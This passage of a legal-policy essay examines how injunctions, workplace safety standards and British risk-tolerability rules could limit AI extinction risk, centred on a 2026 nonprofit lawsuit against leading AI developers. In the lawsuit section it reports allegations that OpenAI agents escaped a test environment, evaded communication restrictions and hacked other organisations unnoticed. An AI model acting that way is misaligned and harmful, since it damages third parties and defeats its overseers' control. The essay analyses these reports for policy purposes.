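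Benefits such as new medicines are harder to count as payment. Patients may have to buy them, and people who would have refused the exchange cannot return what they receive. Soares also asks how much credit a company can fairly claim for future benefits, since another group might provide the same ones a little later and more safely. If a more careful developer would have produced the same medicines two years later, the first developer can count only the two years of earlier treatment towards what it owes patients.

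## Lawsuits to stop AI development

Fees, insurance and damages put a price on a risk and usually let the developer decide whether to take it. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. An injunction can take effect before any harm, so it does not depend on anyone surviving to sue. In November 2026 four American nonprofits asked a California judge to order five leading AI developers to stop building more capable systems.

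### When money is not enough

English common-law courts traditionally awarded money. A separate court, the Chancery, could order people to do or not do something, but generally only if money would not be an adequate remedy. American courts inherited this "irreparable injury rule". If blasting cracks a villager's floor, the villager gets damages, but can ask a judge to stop the next blast if it would bring down the house with the family inside.

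Keating quotes the legal scholar Douglas Laycock's version of the rule, under which money is adequate only if it can replace the specific thing the victim lost. By that standard, money is often inadequate for a broken leg, let alone a death.

Lichtman (2006), in *Irreparable Benefits*, describes three kinds of harm that courts call irreparable. For some, such as losing the companionship of a child, no plausible payment could compensate the victim. For others, a payment would be enough, but the injurer cannot afford it or has hidden the money. Most belong to a third kind, where some payment would fully compensate the victim but the court cannot work out how much. Judges often place patent infringement and limits on free speech in this third group.

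Extinction would be irreparable on all these grounds. The nonprofits can argue that smaller catastrophes would be too by pointing to Anthropic's warning to investors, cited in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), that insurers might be unable to cover the losses. If a developer can neither insure against a harm nor pay for it, that helps show that damages are an inadequate remedy.

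### The American tests

Irreparable harm does not guarantee an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a jury had found that eBay infringed a patent, and an appeals court thought an injunction should follow almost automatically. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. To get a permanent injunction, a plaintiff must show that

- it has suffered an irreparable injury,
- money and other legal remedies are inadequate,
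- the balance of hardships between the two sides favours an order, and
- an order would not harm the public interest.

A preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is going on, raises a harder problem because the judge has not yet heard all the evidence. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar off southern California because it could injure whales. Lower courts had asked only whether irreparable harm was possible, but the Supreme Court held that it must be likely. The Court added that the Navy's need to train its crews would have outweighed the harm to the whales anyway.

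The main obstacle for anyone who sues over extinction is the requirement in *Winter* that harm be "likely". The hypothetical training run with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone has an expected death toll of 800,000, but it would almost certainly kill nobody, so a judge who applied *Winter* literally would refuse to stop it. The same judge might stop a developer from doing something that would probably destroy one irreplaceable painting.

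Some judges would stop an activity at a lower probability of harm if the harm would be more severe. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a chemical waste dump above an abandoned coal mine in the village of Wilsonville, although the state had licensed it. The majority found that serious harm was highly probable. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought a lower probability should be enough when the threatened harm is severe.

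Judge Richard Posner had a similar idea in 1986, when he turned the test for preliminary injunctions into a formula. A court should grant the injunction if

*P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd*

- *P* is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial.
- *Hp* is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court wrongly refuses.
- *Hd* is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants the order.

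Suppose a halt during the lawsuit would cost developers $500 billion they could never recover, a life is valued at $10 million, and the court counts the expected harm to everyone alive. The chance of winning that the plaintiffs need to get that halt then depends almost entirely on how dangerous the court thinks AI is.

| Chance of extinction during the lawsuit | Expected harm | Chance of winning that the plaintiffs need |
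|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.2 trillion | About 6 per cent |
| 1 in a million | $82 billion | About 86 per cent |
| 1 in a billion | $82 million | About 99.98 per cent |

A court using the formula would therefore still have to settle the dispute over the probability. The formula also treats the chance of winning as independent of the size of the danger, but plaintiffs in a case like this would win largely by proving that the danger is serious.

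*eBay* and *Winter* bind federal courts, but the nonprofits sued in a California state court. Judges there weigh both the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer before the case is decided, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker one on the other. This test is closer to Posner's formula than to *Winter*, and it gives the nonprofits a better chance than they would have in federal court.

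### The Large Hadron Collider

Courts have heard claims of a risk to everyone before. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN was about to switch on near Geneva. They feared that it might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. They sued CERN and the U.S. Department of Energy, which had helped pay for the collider.

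The two men relied mainly on a law that requires an environmental review before any major federal action. The judge dismissed the case that September. She found no major federal action to review, because the United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and did not control the collider. She acknowledged that scientists disagreed about what the collider might do, but did not decide who was right.

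In 2010, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on a different ground, that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff in federal court needs an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. The judges called Wagner's fear speculative. They added that the lack of an American environmental report would not cause the Earth's destruction, and that an American court could not control a European laboratory.

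Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also rejected a complaint about the collider in 2010. It held that a plaintiff who claims an experiment could destroy the Earth must still explain how. Without a rule like this, anyone could stop any activity by alleging a large enough disaster.

No American court ever weighed the evidence on the collider's safety, though that evidence was good. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and other bodies for billions of years with at least as much energy as the collider's collisions, and dense stars that would have trapped any dangerous black holes produced this way still exist.

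### Eric Johnson's proposal for judges

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric E. Johnson asks what a judge should have done if the case had reached that point, and argues that the usual methods fail. Cost-benefit analysis gives absurd results when one possible outcome is the end of the world, because almost any chance of it outweighs everything else. The judge cannot check the physics, and most of the people who can are particle physicists whose careers benefit from the experiment.

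Johnson proposes that judges examine how the experts reached their conclusion. Judges can ask whether the underlying theory is well established, whether the calculations could contain mistakes, and whether the people who did them had reasons to prefer one answer. They can also check whether the organisation shows signs of groupthink or a poor attitude to risk.

CERN's record on the first of these questions was mixed. Physicists initially thought the collider was far too weak to make black holes. In 2001 some of them predicted that it might make one every second, and the case for safety then relied on the theory that such black holes would evaporate at once. Nobody had observed that happening, so in 2008 physicists published further arguments based on stars. A judge might reasonably worry that the conclusion stayed the same while the reasons for it kept changing, though the later arguments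 were also better.

When a study estimates a tiny probability of disaster, the possibility that the study is wrong matters a great deal. Suppose a safety study puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such study in a thousand contains a serious error. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when the study is wrong, the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. A judge who doesn't understand the physics can still say something useful about how often experts make errors.

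AI developers would probably do worse than CERN on Johnson's questions. CERN had a theory that described most of what happens in its machine, whereas AI developers concede that they do not fully understand how their models work. Their financial success also depends on building more of them. However, neither side has evidence comparable to the cosmic-ray evidence in CERN's case, so a judge who found the developers' assurances unreliable would still not know how large the danger is.

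### The nonprofits' case

On 12 November 2026, four organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the online child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) counts seven defendants because OpenAI and SpaceX each appear as two legal entities.

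Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing artificial general intelligence, which would match people across most kinds of thinking, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
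- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs say the last two have already happened. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, and Irreplaceable Education Fund alleges that OpenAI did not find out until days later. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, adds that the agents first found ways to communicate with one another despite restrictions meant to prevent it. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident, and Hugging Face has published its findings. The complaint also covers an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

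The plaintiffs want the court to bar the defendants from developing or deploying anything more capable than their most advanced systems as of the date of the lawsuit. They also want a ban on AI systems conducting or directing research into more capable AI on their own. Under this wording, the companies could keep selling their existing models but not release more capable ones.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

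The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which applies to any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, whether or not the victim is a competitor. A private plaintiff can obtain an injunction or the return of money and property, but not damages. The law is therefore unusually well suited to a harm that no payment could make up for.

A practice is "unlawful" if it violates another law, and a private plaintiff can often sue over the violation even if that law gives them no right to sue. The hacking claims fit this best, since breaking into computers is already a crime, though a company might answer that it never intended the break-ins. A law against training a more capable model is harder to name, so the plaintiffs may need to argue that the training is "unfair". Some courts judge unfairness by weighing a practice's harm against its usefulness, which would require a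 judge to decide whether the benefits of advanced AI justify the danger.

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling that made paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. That precedent helps plaintiffs who can show that a company knew its product was dangerous. But it concerned paint that was already in homes, while most of the harm in the AI case lies in the future.

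A private person who sues directly over a public nuisance must show a special injury, different from everyone else's. Extinction would kill everybody, so no individual could show such an injury from extinction alone. The nonprofits may avoid this problem because they sue under the Unfair Competition Law and use nuisance only to show that the conduct is unlawful.

To have standing under California's Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofits must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, a requirement for private plaintiffs since 2004. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the nonprofits claim to have diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that AI threatens. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar claim in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time helping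 its members respond to an insurer's policy. The time has to serve a mission the group already had, and time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count.

If this works, the nonprofits will avoid the objection that defeated Wagner, because they have already lost the staff time, whether or not AI ever kills anyone. But that loss only gives them standing to sue. It is trivial compared with the cost of halting an industry, so the plaintiffs will have to justify the order by the danger to everyone, and the court will have to assess that danger.

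### Executives' own warnings

Unlike the collider's operators, who always maintained that it was safe, the leaders of AI companies have repeatedly said that their technology might not be, and the plaintiffs build much of their case on those statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and SpaceX's Elon Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction". A Google DeepMind paper lists permanently destroying humanity among the possible harms.

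These statements make it much harder for the companies to call the danger imaginary. They also help show that the companies knew about the danger, and such knowledge mattered in the lead paint case.

These statements are weaker evidence of probability. Amodei's 25 per cent covers many bad outcomes besides extinction and is not tied to any date, and he also gave a 75 per cent chance that things go well. If "likely" means more likely than not, even his figure is too low to satisfy *Winter*. Altman's remark is more than a decade old, and he followed it by saying that there would be great companies in the meantime. A judge could not use any of these figures to determine how much danger the next model would add.

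An executive could also have issued such warnings to encourage caution or regulation. If courts treat candour as a reason to shut a company down, its lawyers will advise everyone to stop talking about the risks. The public would then know less about the danger, and future plaintiffs would have fewer statements to cite.

### Florida and eight other states

State governments have asked for narrower orders against OpenAI alone. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued in June 2026, accusing the company of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is and of harming children. In September he asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states filed suits in October, mainly claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The table draws on a Reuters report, Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking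 halt to frontier AI development* (2026), and on Hetzscholdt and Bot Mutiny.

| Plaintiffs | Development they want the court to stop | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits | Anything more capable than the defendants' best systems, and AI-directed AI research | No response filed and no ruling |
| Florida | New OpenAI models without outside oversight | Motion pending |
| Eight states | Self-improving OpenAI models, unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values | No ruling reported |

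OpenAI could satisfy Florida's condition by accepting an overseer. But the eight states' condition might amount to a ban on self-improving models, since nobody yet knows how to ensure that a very capable system shares human values.

After Florida went to the judge in September, Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said that training of its most capable models was on hold and that the company would restart it only with further safeguards. He added that safety standards should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". If so, OpenAI halted training after Florida requested an injunction, without any court ruling, though the July hacking incident had given it reasons to pause apart from the lawsuit. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

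In the nonprofits' case, Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. The companies will probably dispute the nonprofits' standing to sue and argue that no law forbids building better models. California courts will not use the Unfair Competition Law to prohibit something that another statute clearly permits, so the companies may also cite the state's 2025 frontier AI law, which regulates developers without requiring them to stop. But a law that regulates an activity does not necessarily permit every way of carrying it out.

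Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive but thinks the plaintiffs conflate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. Experts cannot predict everything an aircraft or a drug will do either, but people use both because testing and monitoring keep the risks acceptable. The comparison helps the companies only if their own testing and monitoring do the same, which the July incident puts in doubt.

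Some of the companies also face the opposite complaint. Bot Mutiny mentions a lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development. Rivals that agree to a pause, even for safety reasons, can risk breaking competition law, which is one argument for having a public authority order the pause.

### Stopping an accident means stopping the activity

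Keating calls injunctions "a blunt instrument" because a court can prevent accidents only by forbidding the activity in which they happen. In Keating's view, injunctions suit activities so harmful that they should stop altogether.

An order telling OpenAI not to let its agents escape would have this problem, because OpenAI never intended them to escape. But a court can forbid a large training run, because starting one is a deliberate decision. The nonprofits ask for something between a ban on accidents and a ban on AI, and the question is whether they draw the line in a good place.

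Judges punish people who disobey injunctions, so they normally insist on wording that specifies exactly what a defendant may not do. "More capable" is hard to define that precisely. A new model might be better at medicine and worse at hacking, or exactly as capable but ten times cheaper to run, so a company could run ten times as many copies for the same money. A fix that made a model more reliable might also make it more capable, so an injunction could block safety improvements.

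A judge could start with a smaller order, such as one to keep tests of AI agents disconnected from the internet. The plaintiffs' best evidence concerns agents that broke out of tests and attacked other people's computers. The order would address that problem directly, and complying would cost little. It might do little about a system that behaves well in tests and causes a catastrophe after release.

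### What a wrongful halt would cost

A court that halts development by mistake causes losses too. Under the standard test for an injunction, courts already consider irreparable harm to the defendant, and Lichtman argues that they should also consider irreparable benefits. When a judge wrongly grants or refuses an injunction, the party that loses the ruling suffers, and the other may keep an undeserved advantage that no later ruling can take away.

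For AI, the first of these points favours the nonprofits. A developer that trains a forbidden model during three years of litigation will have learned how to do it, and a ruling against the developer cannot take that knowledge away. The second point matters little here, because nonprofits do not sell competing models.

The largest losses from a wrongful halt might fall on people outside the case. If a more capable system would have found a cure two years earlier, patients who die in those two years cannot be compensated either. Judges can consider these patients under the public interest, but the patients are as hard to count as the victims of a possible catastrophe. Still, a court can lift the injunction if later research shows that the next models are safe. Most of the benefits would still arrive, but late, while extinction would be permanent.

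A court-ordered freeze would bind only the companies in the case. Developers in China could keep building AI, and the Trump administration has so far avoided large-scale regulation for fear of helping them. If less careful developers took the lead, a freeze in California could make a catastrophe more likely. But if the American companies are well ahead and others mostly follow their methods, a freeze would slow everyone down. A judge in San Francisco is poorly equipped to determine which would happen.

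California normally requires anyone who obtains a preliminary injunction to post a bond, which pays the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. No nonprofit could guarantee $500 billion, so the plaintiffs are judgment-proof, just as the developers would be if their AI caused human extinction. A judge who demanded a full bond would prevent the nonprofits from getting a preliminary order however strong their evidence was, while a small bond would leave the companies to bear the loss from a mistaken halt.

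### Whether judges should decide

A decision to halt a technology affects people all over the world, but a trial judge hears the evidence that two sides choose to present, has few or no technical staff, and answers at most to the voters of one county. Hetzscholdt points out that proving AI is dangerous does not prove that the law lets a court stop an entire field of development. California judges have sometimes declined to hear Unfair Competition Law claims that would make them set complex economic policy, and they could do the same with a suit to stop AI development.

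One reasonable reply is that California's legislature made the Unfair Competition Law deliberately broad and told courts to apply it, so a judge who does so is not seizing power from elected politicians. Another is that if every court declines to examine the danger, as the American courts did with the collider, the only people who assess it may be those who profit from the work. A judge could use Johnson's questions to test the companies' assurances without settling the science, and an order like Florida's would leave the technical judgement to an outside overseer.

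Neither reply makes a judge the best body to set rules for an industry. The Associated Press reports that the Democrats, who won back control of Congress in November 2026, have stressed the need to regulate AI. A statute limiting dangerous models would also strengthen cases like the nonprofits', because plaintiffs could point to a specific law that a developer had broken.

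## Safety limits that do not depend on compensation

A statute limiting dangerous AI models would have to set a limit on acceptable risk. Regulators already set such limits for pesticides, factories and power stations, usually without considering whether anyone could pay the victims, and often nobody could. A person who develops cancer at 60 can rarely prove which factory's fumes caused it, so the legal limit on fumes protects people far more than the prospect of damages does.

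### Three standards of precaution

Keating thinks regulation before the harm has to make up for the weakness of wrongful death damages. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, compares three standards in American law that a regulator could apply:

- **Cost-justified precaution** means spending on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm.
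- **Feasible precaution** means reducing every significant risk as far as possible without destroying the activity that creates it.
- **A safe level** means reducing the risk until it is no longer significant, whatever that costs.

Suppose dust from the blasting company's drills exposes each of its 100 workers to a 1-in-1,000 annual risk of death. The company earns $5 million a year in profit, and its competitors are in the same position. The regulator values preventing a death at $14.2 million and treats an annual risk of one in a million as insignificant.

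| Precaution | Cost a year | Risk to each worker afterwards | Value of the deaths prevented each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | $500,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $710,000 |
| Ventilation as well | Another $2 million | 1 in 10,000 | $568,000 |
| Remote-controlled drills as well | Another $20 million | 1 in a million | About $141,000 |

The cost-justified standard requires only the masks. The feasible standard adds ventilation, because the company would still make $2.5 million a year. The safe level also requires the drills, which no blasting company could afford, so the blasting would have to stop.

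Congress uses a safe level as the standard mainly for food, air and water. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 allows pesticide residue on food only if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", and requires regulators to add a safety margin for infants and children. A 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act is meant to keep the lifetime cancer risk from regulated emissions below one in a million for the person most exposed.

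A federal appeals court went further in *Hercules v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1978), a case about toxic discharges into water. According to Keating, the court held that the agency could ignore cost and had to guard against dangers that scientists did not yet fully understand, even if nobody could estimate how likely they were. Without such an estimate, nobody can set a risk fee or punitive damages for AI risks.

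### The Benzene and Cotton Dust cases

Benzene, which workers encounter in oil refineries, causes leukaemia. In the late 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and chose the lowest level it thought industry could achieve.

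The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. Justice Stevens's lead opinion held that OSHA must find a risk significant before setting a limit. He wrote that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without thinking of either as unsafe. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly insignificant, but said a reasonable person might think a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol fumes is significant.

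Stevens put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed. An AI regulator with the same burden would have to show that the chance of a catastrophe was probably significant, not that a catastrophe was probable. Stevens also let OSHA make cautious assumptions about carcinogens, as long as reputable scientists supported those assumptions. An AI regulator could cite reputable scientists who think the risk of extinction is high, but developers could cite others who think it is negligible.

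The Cotton Dust case, *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), concerned what happens after an agency has found a significant risk. Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung disease, and about 35,000 current and former American cotton workers, one in twelve, had the most disabling form. OSHA set a general limit of 200 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air. It knew that some workers would still fall ill, but it rejected a limit of 100 because the industry lacked the technology to meet it. For weaving, OSHA allowed up to 750 because even massive spending could not bring the dust lower.

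The textile companies argued that OSHA should have weighed costs against benefits. The Court answered that Congress had already weighed them, and had put workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting it was achievable. OSHA only had to show that the industry as a whole would stay profitable and competitive, even if some weaker mills closed.

A "feasible" limit can still be demanding. A federal appeals court upheld a limit on emissions from coke ovens that the most modern ovens met only a third of the time. In a 1980 decision upholding OSHA's limit on airborne lead, Judge Skelly Wright wrote that the agency could require levels no factory had ever reached, and could not leave workers to suffer "while it awaits the Godot of scientific certainty". But OSHA had to show that somebody had at least conceived of methods likely to work. That would be hard to show for the most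 capable AI systems, since nobody yet knows how to make them safe.

OSHA generally presumes that an industry can afford a rule that costs less than 1 per cent of its revenue. It rejected one strict limit for electroplating that would have cost the industry 65 per cent of its profits.

### Why "feasible" cannot decide whether to build something

A feasible precaution is one that allows the activity to continue, so the feasibility standard assumes that the activity should continue. If the safest achievable way to train a model still left a 1-in-100 chance of extinction, the standard would permit the training. A safe-level standard would forbid it, because the remaining risk is significant.

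In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating defends the feasibility standard by appealing to the value of the activities it protects. Keating argues that Americans have built their lives around petroleum and cotton, and that shutting down those industries could hurt the workers more than the remaining danger does. Closing the cotton mills but sparing equally dangerous industries would also be unfair, and closing them all would be intolerable. Keating accepts that the standard is only as plausible as the judgement that keeping the activity is worth more than reaching the safe level.

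That judgement is easier to defend for the AI systems people already use than for the next generation. Hospitals and software companies might struggle without today's models, but nobody relies on models that do not exist yet. Whether a ban on training more capable models counts as a feasible precaution therefore depends on how a regulator describes the activity. If the activity is selling AI services, it can continue under the ban, so the ban could be feasible. If the activity is developing frontier models, the ban ends it and so cannot be feasible. The standard provides no way to choose between these descriptions.

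Keating (2003), in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, also worries that OSHA treats an industry's market success as proof that the industry is worth its dangers. Assault weapons sell well partly because they are good for killing people. If a regulator took those sales as evidence of the weapons' value, it could not require any change that made them less useful. Strong demand for AI likewise shows that customers expect to gain from it, but not that their gain justifies the danger to everyone else.

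Keating thinks the safe level is appropriate only if reaching it doesn't deprive people of something as important as their health. A rich country can require safe pesticide levels because it would lose only some crop yield, but a country where the same rule caused malnutrition might reasonably accept more residue. An AI developer could make a similar argument about medicines, because a patient who dies waiting for a cure loses as much as the victim of an accident, but not about cheaper advertising or better video games.

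### The case for cost-benefit analysis

Many legal scholars think only the cost-justified standard makes sense. Masur and Posner (2010), in *Against Feasibility Analysis*, conclude that the feasibility standard regulates both too much and too little, and that nothing justifies it. Because the standard depends on how much an industry can spend and still survive, a very profitable industry might have to spend $500 million to prevent one death, while a struggling industry could go on causing 50 deaths a year because a $20 million filter would bankrupt it. Cost-benefit analysis would spare the profitable industry that expense and require the struggling one to install the filter, even if it had to close as a result.

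Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, argues more broadly that philosophers who reject cost-benefit analysis use it anyway. They say that people may take risks if they are careful, but they weigh costs against benefits when they explain what "careful" means. Stanford Law School's *On Trolley Cars, Blame, and Other Diversions* gives the example of speed limits. Lowering the limit to 45 miles an hour would save lives, lowering it to 10 would save more, and only a ban on driving would remove the risk entirely. Anyone who chooses a speed limit over a ban has decided that some convenience is worth some deaths.

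Keating replies that a regulator can weigh costs without counting every benefit. He adapts an example from Scanlon in which fallen equipment has trapped a television technician, who is in agony and may die. The station can free the technician only by interrupting a programme that millions are watching. If the viewers' small disappointments could be added together, a large enough audience would justify leaving the technician there. Most people reject that conclusion, and Keating thinks they are right to, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to a life. He also observes that people rescue trapped miners whenever they can, without first asking whether the money would save more lives elsewhere.

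Driesen (2011), in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation*, defends the feasibility standard using economists' own criterion, well-being. He argues that extra spending adds little to people's well-being once their basic needs are met, so a rule that slightly raises everyone's prices does little harm, while widespread plant closures do a lot. He adds that many of the practical defects Masur and Posner identify in feasibility analysis would also affect cost-benefit analysis.

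Keating's example shows that a consistent rule can exclude trivial benefits, which answers the claim that cost-benefit analysis is the only option. But a regulator can't use the example to decide where a risk becomes significant, so Fried's question about the speed limit still applies. Keating answers that removing every risk would mean stopping all activity. That explains why there must be a threshold, but not why it should be one in a million instead of one in 100,000.

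His argument also fits extinction imperfectly, because it concerns activities that are certain to injure somebody, such as running cotton mills, while a risky training run will most likely hurt nobody. Another of his points applies more strongly to extinction than to cotton dust. He argues that the law can be fair to victims of a reparable harm by making the injurer pay afterwards, but that when a harm is irreparable, the terms on which people face the risk have to be fair from the start.

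### When the safe level is too lax

According to Keating, the safe level is normally the strictest of the three standards, but a risk of extinction can make cost-benefit analysis stricter. Suppose a training run would bring net benefits of $20 billion and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. A regulator that took one in a million as its safe level would approve the run if the chance were slightly lower. But if a life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is $82 billion, four times the benefits, so cost-benefit analysis would forbid it.

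The one-in-a-million threshold applies to each person separately. This works well enough for a chemical plant, because only a few people live close to it and the risk to everyone else is much lower. With a risk of extinction, all 8.2 billion people face the full risk, so a regulator also needs a rule that takes account of how many people could die at once.

### Britain's tolerability framework

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has such a rule. It developed its approach after a public inquiry in the 1980s into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that the public could debate them. HSE did so for nuclear power in 1988 and extended the framework to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

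HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk to secure certain benefits, on the understanding that somebody is controlling it properly and will keep trying to reduce it. The framework sets these annual limits on each person's chance of death:

| Who faces the risk | Normally unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
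| Members of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

Above the upper limit, HSE would normally rule out an activity whatever its benefits. Between the two limits, the company must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". It may reject a precaution only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. This test comes from a 1949 case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed. A company prosecuted under British law must prove that it could not reasonably have done more, whereas the Benzene ruling requires the regulator to prove its case first.

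The requirement for gross disproportion favours safety. At the Sizewell inquiry, HSE suggested that for high risks to the public, a precaution might be worth taking even if it cost ten times the value of its benefit. If a precaution cut the annual chance of extinction from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000, it would prevent 41,000 expected deaths a year. At $10 million a life, that is worth $410 billion, so a developer might have to spend up to $4.1 trillion a year on it. No company could afford that, and the regulator would have to decide whether to let the activity continue without the precaution.

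None of these limits depends on whether victims will receive compensation. A British regulator can therefore call a risk tolerable without any promise of compensation, and routinely does. But a separate law has required most British employers to insure against injuries to their staff since the early 1970s, so the limits have always operated alongside compulsory insurance.

### From 50 deaths to 8.2 billion

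HSE's rule for large accidents says that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated chance is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. If the tolerable chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for extinction follows in two steps:

*50 deaths × 1/5,000 a year = 0.01 expected deaths a year*

*0.01 ÷ 8.2 billion deaths = about 1 in 820 billion a year*

The table compares this result with other ways of applying existing rules to extinction. The last row uses the approach of Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites, where the tolerable chance of an accident falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely.

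| Rule applied to extinction | Highest chance a year |
|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million |
| HSE's 50-death rule, extended in proportion | 1 in 820 billion |
| The same rule, extended by the square | About 1 in 130 billion billion |

These answers differ so much that the choice of method matters more than anything a regulator could learn about AI. HSE based its 50-death rule on the risk British society had been willing to tolerate from the oil and gas installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. The rule applies to a single industrial site and the people who live around it, so multiplying the deaths by 164 million takes it far beyond anything HSE considered.

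Nobody could show that an activity met the proportional limit, because the chance of a serious error in the safety study would be far larger than 1 in 820 billion. An asteroid like the one that helped kill the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, about 8,000 times as often as the limit would allow, though some people might survive the impact. A rule that strict, applied to every conceivable route to extinction, might forbid a lot of ordinary research.

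Even a proportional limit may be too generous. It counts only people alive today, and it applies to each site separately, so 20 developers could each use the full allowance. HSE's idea of a tolerable risk also assumes that someone will keep the risk under review, which would be impossible after extinction.

The calculation is therefore a poor source for an exact limit, but it supports a rougher conclusion. A developer that does one training run a year with a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction exceeds the proportional limit by a factor of 82 million. Even if the right limit were a million times more lenient, the developer would exceed it by a factor of 82. A regulator could approve the run only by considering each person's risk and ignoring how many people shared it, and even then the run would carry the maximum risk that HSE tolerates for the public.

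### What redress does, and what could replace it

A limit set before harm occurs can do only part of the work of redress. The table lists five functions of redress and the nearest substitute for each.

| What redress provides | Substitute before the harm | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Payments to everyone exposed | Anything for the loss itself |
| Deterrence | Licences, risk fees and prosecution for endangering people | A penalty that rises with the actual damage |
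| Information from claims | Compulsory incident reports and inspections | Outsiders with a personal reason to investigate |
| Acknowledgement of a wrong | A duty to justify the risk in public, and an official finding against anyone who breaks the limit | An answer to the people who were killed |
| Public acceptance | Inquiries and votes | The agreement of people abroad |

Of liability's functions, deterrence is the one that other laws can best replace. British prosecutors can bring a case before anyone is injured. In the early 1990s they won a conviction against the trustees of the Science Museum in London because bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease might have escaped from its cooling towers and reached passers-by. The Court of Appeal held that exposing the public to a possible danger was enough, so the prosecution did not have to show that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. A similar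 law for AI could punish a developer that trained a dangerous model without the required safeguards, even if nothing went wrong. The law would deter developers only if inspectors discovered violations, and fines would have to be large to worry a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

The information that lawsuits provide is harder to replace. A villager with a cracked floor goes to court knowing something the blasting company may have missed or would prefer to hide, and can make the company hand over its records. An incident report depends on the company noticing the problem and describing it honestly, and OpenAI allegedly did not notice for days that its agents had escaped. Protecting whistleblowers and giving inspectors access to a developer's systems both help. Claims from smaller AI accidents will also continue to provide information, since those accidents leave people who can sue.

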